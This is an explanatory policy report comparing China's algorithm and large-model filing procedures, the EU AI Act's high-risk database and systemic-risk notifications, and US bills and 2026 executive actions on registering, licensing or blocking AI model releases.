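# China's algorithm registry compared with the EU AI Act database and US proposals to register or license AI models

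## Who has to register what in China, the EU and the United States?

An AI register is an official list of AI systems, or of the companies that build them, based on information that developers must give a public authority. China has run one since 2022. The European Union's 2024 AI Act provides for one, but it has not opened yet. In the United States, a July 2026 bill that Congress has not passed would create a federal register of large AI developers.

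These arrangements impose three kinds of duty. Registration puts a developer or system on record with an authority, without requiring the authority's approval. Notification means telling an authority that a model has crossed a legal threshold, and the developer may never appear in a public register. Licensing means that nobody may release a model until an authority approves it. The official names don't reliably show which duty applies. The Chinese procedure is called *beian*, usually translated as "filing", but for chatbots it comes close to licensing. The American bill sounds like licensing because it would forbid large developers to operate without a current statement on file, but they would only have to complete a form and pay a fee.

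As of December 2026, companies must already follow China's filing rules and notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about the most capable models. The EU database is late, and the US register is only a proposal.

### China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), based its register on three sets of rules. The first, from March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks what people see in a feed or an online shop. Rules on "deep synthesis", which largely means AI-generated media, followed late that year. In July 2023 the Interim Measures for generative AI added chatbots and similar services.

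The basic duty hardly changed. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes Article 24 of the 2022 rules. A provider must report its name, the form and field of its service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. The deadline falls after launch, which suggests that the drafters wanted to keep a record of services rather than approve them in advance.

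All three sets of Chinese rules apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", but they define neither phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a study of the Chinese and British registers, finds that in practice the filing requirement covers every public-facing AI service in China. That includes chatbots, image generators and APIs (interfaces through which other software can call a model) that are open to users, even if the developer is foreign. Whether a model must go through filing therefore depends on whether the public can use it, regardless of its size.

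It is not always clear what counts as "public-facing", though. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and heard from industry insiders that officials read the term broadly, sometimes applying it to products meant only for business customers. The deep-synthesis rules also distinguish companies that serve end users from those that supply "technical support" to other firms, and both must file. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for its enterprise products, so the number of filings can differ from the number of models.

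Since 2023 China has had two parallel procedures. The older one, the algorithm filing, is done entirely online. A company submits its business licence, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, details of the product and a self-assessment report. The CAC provides separate report templates for seven kinds of algorithm, from content filters to generative AI. The company must report changes within ten working days and, if it shuts down a recommendation service, cancel the filing within twenty. Bit Wise's sources describe this procedure as relatively easy and largely a formality.

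Public-facing generative products also need a large-model filing, which requires much more than the algorithm filing. A company typically completes the algorithm filing first. For the large-model filing, it must supply its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and officials test the model itself. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the company or the CAC starts this second stage.

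None of this is obvious from the 2023 measures. Article 17 only requires generative AI providers to follow the 2022 filing procedure and carry out a security assessment. Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for the mixture of online paperwork, consultation and testing that companies go through. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." That has partly happened, as a national standard on generative AI safety took effect in 2025 and is now the de facto benchmark for large-model filings. But the regulations still don't set out the most demanding requirement a foreign company faces.

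Pi and colleagues distinguish filing from a simplified registration (*dengji*), which serves mainly for record-keeping and requires no substantive approval beforehand. They define this route by its lighter scrutiny and not by the type of product, so it is unclear whether it serves apps built on a model that another company has already filed, though that would make sense because the authorities have already tested the model. Article 17 makes no exception for such apps, so the upstream filing may not cover them.

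### The European Union

In the EU, whether an AI system must be registered depends on its intended use. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk unless an exemption applies. Article 49 of the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the registration duties.

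Under Article 49(1), the provider of a high-risk system must register itself and the system in the EU database before selling the system or putting it into service. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name. Providers based outside Europe have the same duty. Systems that act as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity or water supply, go on national registers instead.

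Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Article 49(2) requires a provider that relies on this self-assessed exemption to register anyway. According to *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, such providers will have to supply less information, and earlier drafts of the 2026 amendments would have removed the requirement to register.

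Most organisations that only use a high-risk system do not have to register, but Article 49(3) of the EU AI Act requires public authorities and those acting for them to register themselves and their use of the system. A welfare office that buys a tool for deciding benefit claims must therefore register, but a private bank that buys a credit-scoring tool does not have to.

It is hard to say when these duties begin. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. Days before it, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed much of the high-risk regime. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but the table of contents beside the European Commission's *Article 71* lists Article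 49 in Section 5, which the legislators did not change.

On a literal reading, companies have had to register since August 2026. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, raised this possibility for the news outlet Euractiv, but also reported that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027, so companies have nowhere to register today. The test for what counts as high-risk is also in Section 1, which does not apply until December 2027, and it is hard to see how a regulator could penalise a company for failing to register a high-risk system before then. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the Annex III rules without singling out registration. That is the sensible date to plan for, although the legislation does not make it clear.

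Older systems may stay out of the EU database for longer. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The database could therefore open without many of the tools that Europeans already encounter.

General-purpose models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products, are not registered in this database, but providers must notify the Commission of those that count as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so falls into this category, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Under Article 52(1), the provider must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning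 that it will.

The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, even without a notification. This part of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. If a company builds a hiring tool on such a model, only the tool belongs in the database.

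### The United States

The United States has no federal register of AI developers. The leading proposal for one is in the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026. This section describes the bill's July text, and later drafts may change or drop the register.

The bill defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. The bill then sorts these developers into tiers by a financial measure that covers the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

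| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | On the register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | No |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yes |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yes |

A company must pass both financial tests to move up a tier. A research company that had spent $3 billion on training but earned almost nothing, because it had no product yet, would therefore not have to register, however powerful its model. It would still have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report on any frontier model it deployed.

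Large developers would file a disclosure statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, giving the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact. In a privately held company, the main owners are those who hold at least 5 percent or did so in the past five years; in a publicly traded company, they are only those who hold at least 50 percent. The company would renew the statement every year and pay a fee to help fund the register. The duty would begin one year after the bill became law, or 90 days after a developer first qualified as large, whichever was later. The penalty for operating without a current statement would be $10,000 a day.

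The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If better methods allowed developers to build dangerous models with less computation, the register would not cover those models until Congress amended the law. The European Commission has more flexibility because the AI Act lets it amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

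States could impose their own filing duties, but the bill would complicate this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office lists New York's RAISE Act among the state safety laws that the bill is meant to displace, along with statutes in California and Illinois. States could no longer impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Those categories do not explicitly include registration. If New York's amended law requires developers to file with a state office, the state could argue that the duty survives, and developers could argue that it is a transparency rule and therefore displaced.

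### Three products under the three systems

Three products illustrate the differences: a consumer chatbot whose underlying model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a CV-screening tool sold to employers, and a frontier model (above 10^26 operations) that its developer uses only in-house. In this hypothetical scenario, each company operates in all three places and the FRONTIER Act has become law.

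| Product | China | European Union | United States (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Algorithm filing and large-model filing | Notification to the Commission about the model; no database entry | Nothing |
| CV-screening tool | Probably nothing | Entry in the EU database | Nothing |
| In-house frontier model | Nothing | Probably nothing | The developer registers, if it is large |

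Only the chatbot clearly triggers a duty in more than one place, and the two duties concern different things. In China, the company that offers the chatbot must file it because the public can use it, regardless of the amount of computation. In Europe, the model's provider must notify because the model's total of 3 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold. If the chatbot company rents the model from another developer, that developer must notify. The American threshold is more than three times this model's total, so the model alone would not require its developer to register.

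The CV-screening tool clearly has to be registered in the EU, since Annex III expressly covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The vendor registers it. A private employer that buys the tool does not have to register, but a city council would have to register its own use. Chinese rules probably do not cover a tool that only recruiters see, though they might under the broad reading that Bit Wise describes, particularly if the tool has generative features. The American register would not cover hiring software of this size.

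The rules differ most for models used only in-house. China requires filing only for models offered as a service to outside users. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate that China had 305 models, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online.

European law reaches a similar result through its definitions. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider of a general-purpose model is someone who places it on the market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. But the two-week period can start as soon as a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, so a company planning a European release may have to notify the Commission well before launch. A developer that used the model in Europe to evaluate its own employees would also need a database entry, because that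 tool would be a high-risk system and "putting into service" includes a company's own use.

The American bill would require a large developer to have a current statement on file to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, even if it keeps the model in-house. The statement would name the company, its owners and its contact people, but would not have to mention the model.

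## What can the public learn from each register?

Chinese regulators collect a lot of information about each algorithm but publish very little of it. The public should be able to learn more about most high-risk systems from the EU database, but police and border systems will go into a section closed to the public. The FRONTIER Act's register would be little more than a list of companies, though other parts of the bill would require those companies to publish safety documents on their own websites.

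### China

For each algorithm filing, the CAC publishes only the algorithm's name, its category, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number. Pi and colleagues compared these with the submission forms and found that companies submit much more, including the model's architecture and logic, its data sources and their measures against risk. Companies also explain how users reach the algorithm inside the product, how many people use it each month and how it protects children. The CAC doesn't publish any of this, and it doesn't publish the self-assessment report or the blocked keywords and test questions in a large-model filing. The keyword list would probably interest outsiders most, because it would show which subjects a chatbot has to avoid.

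The first filings were not very informative either. The CAC released thirty of them in August 2022, from companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that most consisted of a single page with six short answers. Their example is "hot search", the list of trending topics on the social network Weibo. In its filing, Weibo described the ranking roughly like this:

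score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du point out that someone who had never seen the algorithm could have guessed this. The formula doesn't show how Weibo measures popularity, over what period, or whether staff can remove a topic by hand.

Officials receive more information than the public does. In screenshots from the registry's user manual, Sheehan and Du found a form on which companies must name every dataset used for training, give its source and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Another page is for uploading the self-assessment as a PDF. But they found no sign that companies hand over the code, and officials may not understand everything they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance's staff "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language"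 in a meeting with the CAC.

According to Pi and colleagues, the CAC also offers no website for searching or filtering the entries. It releases them in batches as Word files, so anyone who wants to count a company's filed algorithms must download the files and combine them. In 2022, Sheehan and Du could access the filings through the registry's web page. Those filings included a short answer on each algorithm's "operating mechanism", which is not among the six items that Pi and colleagues list. The entries may have become less detailed since then, or the two studies may describe different documents.

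Pi and colleagues combined the files. They closely read the Chinese and British rules, guidance and forms, and counted the entries that each government has published. As of November 2025, they found 5,822 Chinese entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations. The register began with recommendation feeds, but 67.3 percent of these entries were generative AI services for end users, and another 20 percent were generative AI supplied to other businesses as technical support.

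Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing (14). Together these five account for less than 2 percent of the total, and 76 percent of the organisations had filed only one algorithm. The number of entries shows how many separate services a company has filed, but it is a poor guide to the company's size or the power of its models. DeepSeek, which launched one of China's best-known models in January 2025, had only two entries, and a large carmaker with a single chatbot might have one. The 76 percent figure therefore doesn't quite support Pi and colleagues' conclusion that most participants are small.

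Counts of filed large models are far lower than counts of algorithm filings. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate that works out to about 137 models. The gap exists partly because the algorithm register also covers recommendation feeds, search tools and delivery scheduling, which don't need a large model, and partly because a company can make several algorithm filings for one model, as Baidu did with ERNIE.

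Neither kind of count reflects new versions. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 generative AI records dating up to November 2025 and found that they track families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for instance, share one DeepSeek entry in Qian's data. The authorities intended one set of filings to record updates, but only a few developers refiled, in 2022 and 2023. The public therefore cannot tell from the records when a company has replaced its model with a much stronger one.

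### The European Union

The EU database has not opened, so the best guide to its contents is Annex VIII of the AI Act, which lists the information in each entry. Article 71 requires the public part to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, which would make it more convenient than a series of Word files. The table below combines the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces with the deletions in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

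| Information in the entry | High-risk system (public) | Self-assessed exemption (public) | High-risk police or border system (closed section) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | No (deleted in 2026) | Yes |
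| Short description of its data and operating logic | Yes | No | No |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if any | Yes | No | No |
| Provider's declaration that it meets the Act's requirements | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Condition that makes it exempt | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable |
| Summary of why that condition applies | Not applicable | No (deleted in 2026) | Not applicable |

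The instructions for use are probably the most valuable item, because Article 13 requires them to cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. A job applicant could read them to learn how well the vendor says a CV-screening tool performs. But the applicant could not find out from the database whether a particular employer uses the tool, because private employers don't register. Someone claiming a welfare benefit could learn more, because a public authority has to register its own entry and link it to the provider's. The authority must also summarise its assessment of how the system affects fundamental rights, and any data protection assessment it had to carry out.

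The Commission and the EU's legislators disagreed about whether providers should have to register systems that they had themselves assessed as exempt. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025) would have ended this duty. The argument for ending it was cost, since a provider that claims the exemption must already document its conclusion that the system poses no significant risk. A public entry can therefore look like extra paperwork for a harmless product.

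But the provider reaches this conclusion alone. National authorities can ask to see the written assessment, but they might not know the system exists if it has no entry in the database. A rejected job applicant has no right to see the assessment. Ending the duty to register would also have given providers a reason to claim the exemption in doubtful cases, since doing so would have kept their systems out of the database.

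The legislators kept the registration duty, and in recital 22 of the European Union regulation they call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". To simplify it, they deleted the list of countries and the short summary of the provider's reasons. The vendor of a CV tool, for example, will still have to state that it relies on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but it won't have to explain publicly why ranking candidates is such a task. This probably saves little work, since the vendor must still write the full assessment. The summary was also the part of the entry that would have helped an outsider judge the claim.

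Article 49(4) sets up the closed section. It covers high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems in those areas, and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read it. Even these readers don't get a description of the system's data and logic, as the table shows, and an authority that uses such a system doesn't have to include its impact assessments. If the provider considers the system exempt, the entry doesn't state which condition the provider relies on. Police have good reasons not to publish every detail of their methods, but those reasons hardly explain why a section that only officials can read should omit the grounds for an exemption.

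Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a separate list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The article sets no deadline and does not specify what the list should include beyond the models themselves. The Commission must also respect trade secrets, so an entry might consist of little more than a name. The Commission can see much more than this, including the evidence that a model has crossed the threshold and, on request, technical documentation on its architecture, number of parameters, training computation and safety testing. Providers must publish a summary of the training content themselves.

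### The United States

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, without their contact information. It isn't clear whether the list would also name the developers' owners. The bill requires only a list of developers, which suggests it would contain only company names. But if so, there would be little need to exclude contact information.

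*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, expects that the Commerce Department, at least, will know who the owners are. But its prediction that the public will finally see who is operating at frontier scale is too broad, because the list would leave out any developer below the revenue threshold, however much it spent on training.

People would learn more from the companies' own websites. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when releasing a new frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers would also publish their safety framework and a copy of their annual audit. A company could black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it would have to justify the redactions and send the Under Secretary the full text. It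 could also delay publishing the report on a confidential release made for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary received the report on time.

Other reports would go only to officials. Developers would report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers would normally send a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. The Under Secretary would have to restrict these reports to staff with a specific need to read them, though state attorneys general could also ask to receive them. From 2028, Congress and the President would get an annual report on the incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. If a company lost control of a model in-house, its entry on the public list would not change.

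### Are thin entries worth publishing?

Some critics dismiss AI registers as "transparency theater". They argue, in Pi and colleagues' summary, that a government can use a register to look open without helping anyone understand or challenge a decision, and that people may end up trusting systems that don't deserve it. Weibo's filing fits this criticism well.

Longer entries do not necessarily solve the problem. Britain's register covers tools used by public bodies, whereas China's is aimed at companies. Anyone can search the British register, and its standard record covers the model, its data, the role of human reviewers and how to appeal. But it had only about eighty records by 2025, and nobody outside the organisation that files a record verifies it. Pi and colleagues examined a 2022 record for a tool meant to help police in Hampshire and Thames Valley grade the risk of domestic abuse.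 It lists 46 risk factors and includes a commitment to an impact assessment before the police start using the tool. By 2025 the police had put the tool on hold but had not added the assessment or updated the record. Pi and colleagues learned about the pause from other sources.

They reply to the critics that even poor entries become useful in large numbers. Qian's analysis supports this. Qian examined short records of who filed what, where and when, and found that private companies have filed most of China's generative models since 2023, and that five provinces account for more than 80 percent of development and deployment. State bodies tend to file narrow tools, such as five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks. Filings also jumped in the months after DeepSeek released R1. Nobody could have learned this from a single entry,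 and it is not what one would expect if Beijing were directing the whole industry.

However, subsidies distort the number of filings. Dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing, and richer areas can pay more, so Qian warns against treating the number of filings as a measure of innovation. The dates are also unreliable, because approval typically takes two to five months, and the records exclude military research and systems that companies use only internally. The records are good evidence of where companies are offering AI to the Chinese public, but not of how advanced Chinese AI has become.

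Critics are right that most individual entries in China's registry are uninformative, but the collection as a whole is still informative. The American list would probably be too short to be useful in the same way. The EU database is more likely to be informative at both levels, because it will describe individual systems in some detail and researchers will be able to analyse the entries in bulk. They could count, for example, how often providers claim an exemption for hiring tools, and on which grounds. Legislators deleted the list of countries from entries for systems claimed to be exempt, so researchers could not compare the figures for France and Poland.

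## Can the government hold back a model before release?

In China, officials can keep a chatbot from the public by refusing to accept the company's filing until they are satisfied with the model. The EU lets companies release almost any system without permission and relies on orders and fines afterwards. No American law requires federal approval before a release. In the summer of 2026, however, the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third model, and members of Congress now propose giving the government formal powers of this kind.

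### China

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms gave officials no obvious way to stop a launch, since companies could file up to ten working days afterward. But Article 27 also required companies to carry out a "security assessment" in line with other state provisions. The 2023 measures on generative AI repeated both duties, so the written rules changed very little.

In practice, the authorities built a test around the second duty. Bit Wise reports that some lawyers first called it "security assessment 2.0", because the state was falling back on a 2018 assessment for new technologies that also involved the police. The CAC now runs the procedure alone, and lawyers call it large-model filing.

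The company first submits its documents and the results of its own tests. It then creates test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC so that officials can question the model before the public can use it. If they dislike its answers, the company fine-tunes the model, training it further to change its behaviour, and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Qian estimates that approval takes two to five months. Officials stay in touch with the company after launch, much as they do with online platforms.

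Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy have given conflicting accounts of how close this system is to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

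To try to settle the question, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Their accounts mostly support Sheehan on public-facing generative AI, but Zhang's description may still be accurate for the many firms that need only the algorithm filing. The interviews are limited evidence because the lawyers contradicted one another on some points and Sheehan commented on a draft of the article.

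Chinese officials can block a launch, but it is unclear how often they do. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes only successful filings, and had counted 190 by August 2024. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. A company might therefore spend a year in the process without officials recording a refusal, which would leave it with no formal decision to challenge.

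It is also unclear who does the testing. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced it to other organisations, which they couldn't name. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward documents to Beijing, and practice may differ between provinces.

The procedure has changed since those interviews. In 2024 the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering whether to reserve the full process for riskier models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and reduce its cost to companies. The 2025 national standard has since given companies a clearer benchmark, and some can use the simplified registration. New public chatbots still have to go through the test.

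### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must register it before putting it on the market, which is earlier than China's original ten-day rule required. No authority approves the entry and the Act sets no waiting period, so a company could register a system and start selling it the same day.

The system must also pass a "conformity assessment", a check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. Under Article 43, providers carry out this assessment themselves for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The vendor of a CV-screening tool, for example, tests its own product, signs a declaration that it complies and registers it.

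The eighth area is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. Here the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official European technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved by a national authority. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator replaces the notified body. These assessors can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate. The Act requires that providers be able to appeal notified bodies' decisions. If the standards aren't ready when the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, many more biometric systems will need outside approval.

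A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower. The fine depends on Article 16, which is one of the postponed provisions and mentions only the registration of high-risk systems. If a provider relies on the self-assessed exemption and doesn't register, the penalty seems to depend on national law, so ignoring the duty may be cheaper in some countries than in others.

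Registration may matter more to companies that sell to governments. Under Article 26(8), a public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database. A vendor of software for welfare offices would lose those customers if it didn't register, even if no regulator fined it.

Once a system is on the market, national authorities can order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it if it is dangerous. They can also reclassify a system if its provider wrongly claimed an exemption.

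The European Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models. A provider that notifies the Commission about a model with systemic risk doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing it. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, and under Article 93 it can "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

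These powers could remove a model from the European market soon after its launch. They are much less useful against harm on the first day, or against a model whose developer has published its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it), because a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

### The United States in practice

The US government began intervening in model releases before Congress had given it any specific power to do so. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. President Trump responded with an executive order on June 2. Its main elements include a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate on cybersecurity, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,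 or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which forced the company to withdraw both from public access. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Amazon had reported a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The government and the industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. One person familiar with the dispute thought such a scale might have made the controls unnecessary.

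OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. On June 26 it introduced GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users that, at the government's request, they were getting a "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, after a delay of about twelve days.

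In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, but declined to publish it. On September 29 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

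The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that "voluntary" is the wrong word, because the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when everyone else may have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the same government carried an implicit threat. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified. It objects mainly to the secrecy, which would let officials, without outsiders knowing, favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested.

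The administration rejects this description. According to Axios, it says the order's provisions are voluntary, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. Altman called the process "very productive". Trump has not invoked the Defense Production Act, the emergency law that President Biden used to make AI companies disclose information.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on OpenAI, but the comparison is imperfect. The export controls removed models that were already public, and OpenAI agreed to its delay. Outsiders don't know what officials would have done if the company had refused. A real licensing system would also give a company some protection through published criteria, a formal decision and probably a right of appeal. OpenAI had none of these, so in that respect its position was weaker than a licence applicant's.

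### Proposals in Congress

The bills in Congress differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under a licensing law, the company has to wait for a license, but if officials only have the power to block a release, the company can go ahead unless they act in time.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have let a new office in the Commerce Department block the release of a frontier model. Before release, the developer would have had to run a government-designed test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the office the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited the release if the safeguards were insufficient.

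A developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, with a 90-day limit in each case. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. But the bill did not expressly forbid a release during the review. It left the Secretary to set timelines by regulation, and without a waiting period a company might have released a model before the office reached a decision. The bill expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

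In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. They would also have to hand over any material officials requested, including code, training data and model weights. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

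This condition requires participation in the tests but doesn't appear to require a good result. The sponsors left the decision about permanent oversight for later. The text on Congress.wiki requires the department to use what it learns to recommend such oversight to Congress, including possible licensing requirements.

The FRONTIER Act has moved towards stronger powers. IAPP's *A view from DC* found that an early version relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over releases. The July 2026 bill, which came about six weeks after the controls on Anthropic, includes a power to block releases, and a November revision kept both the audits and this power.

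The July text requires the very largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the government. The models themselves don't need a licence. The auditor assesses whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. It can't stop a release, but if it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

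The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if the developer used it only in-house. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's summary, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90, so together they could hold back a model for about four and a half months. The Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

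This power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be some way off. A court might well read the definition more strictly.

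The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like a response to the events of June, but it might not prevent a repeat, because the Commerce Department could argue that it was imposing export controls for another national security reason.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with similar figures for deaths and damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The main difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court before blocking a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

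The SAFE AI Act is less developed: Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026 and are still asking experts for advice on the text. The plan combines government testing with a power to block models. Jacobs describes this power as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. These standards differ because a company might fail to show that its model is safe even if officials can't show that it is dangerous. The final text will have to specify which standard determines whether a model can be released.

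Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require approval before release, which makes it a licensing bill in the ordinary sense. In September, Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and for a law requiring them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

Other proposals would let the government block models without requiring developers to hold a licence. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models. Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's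 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

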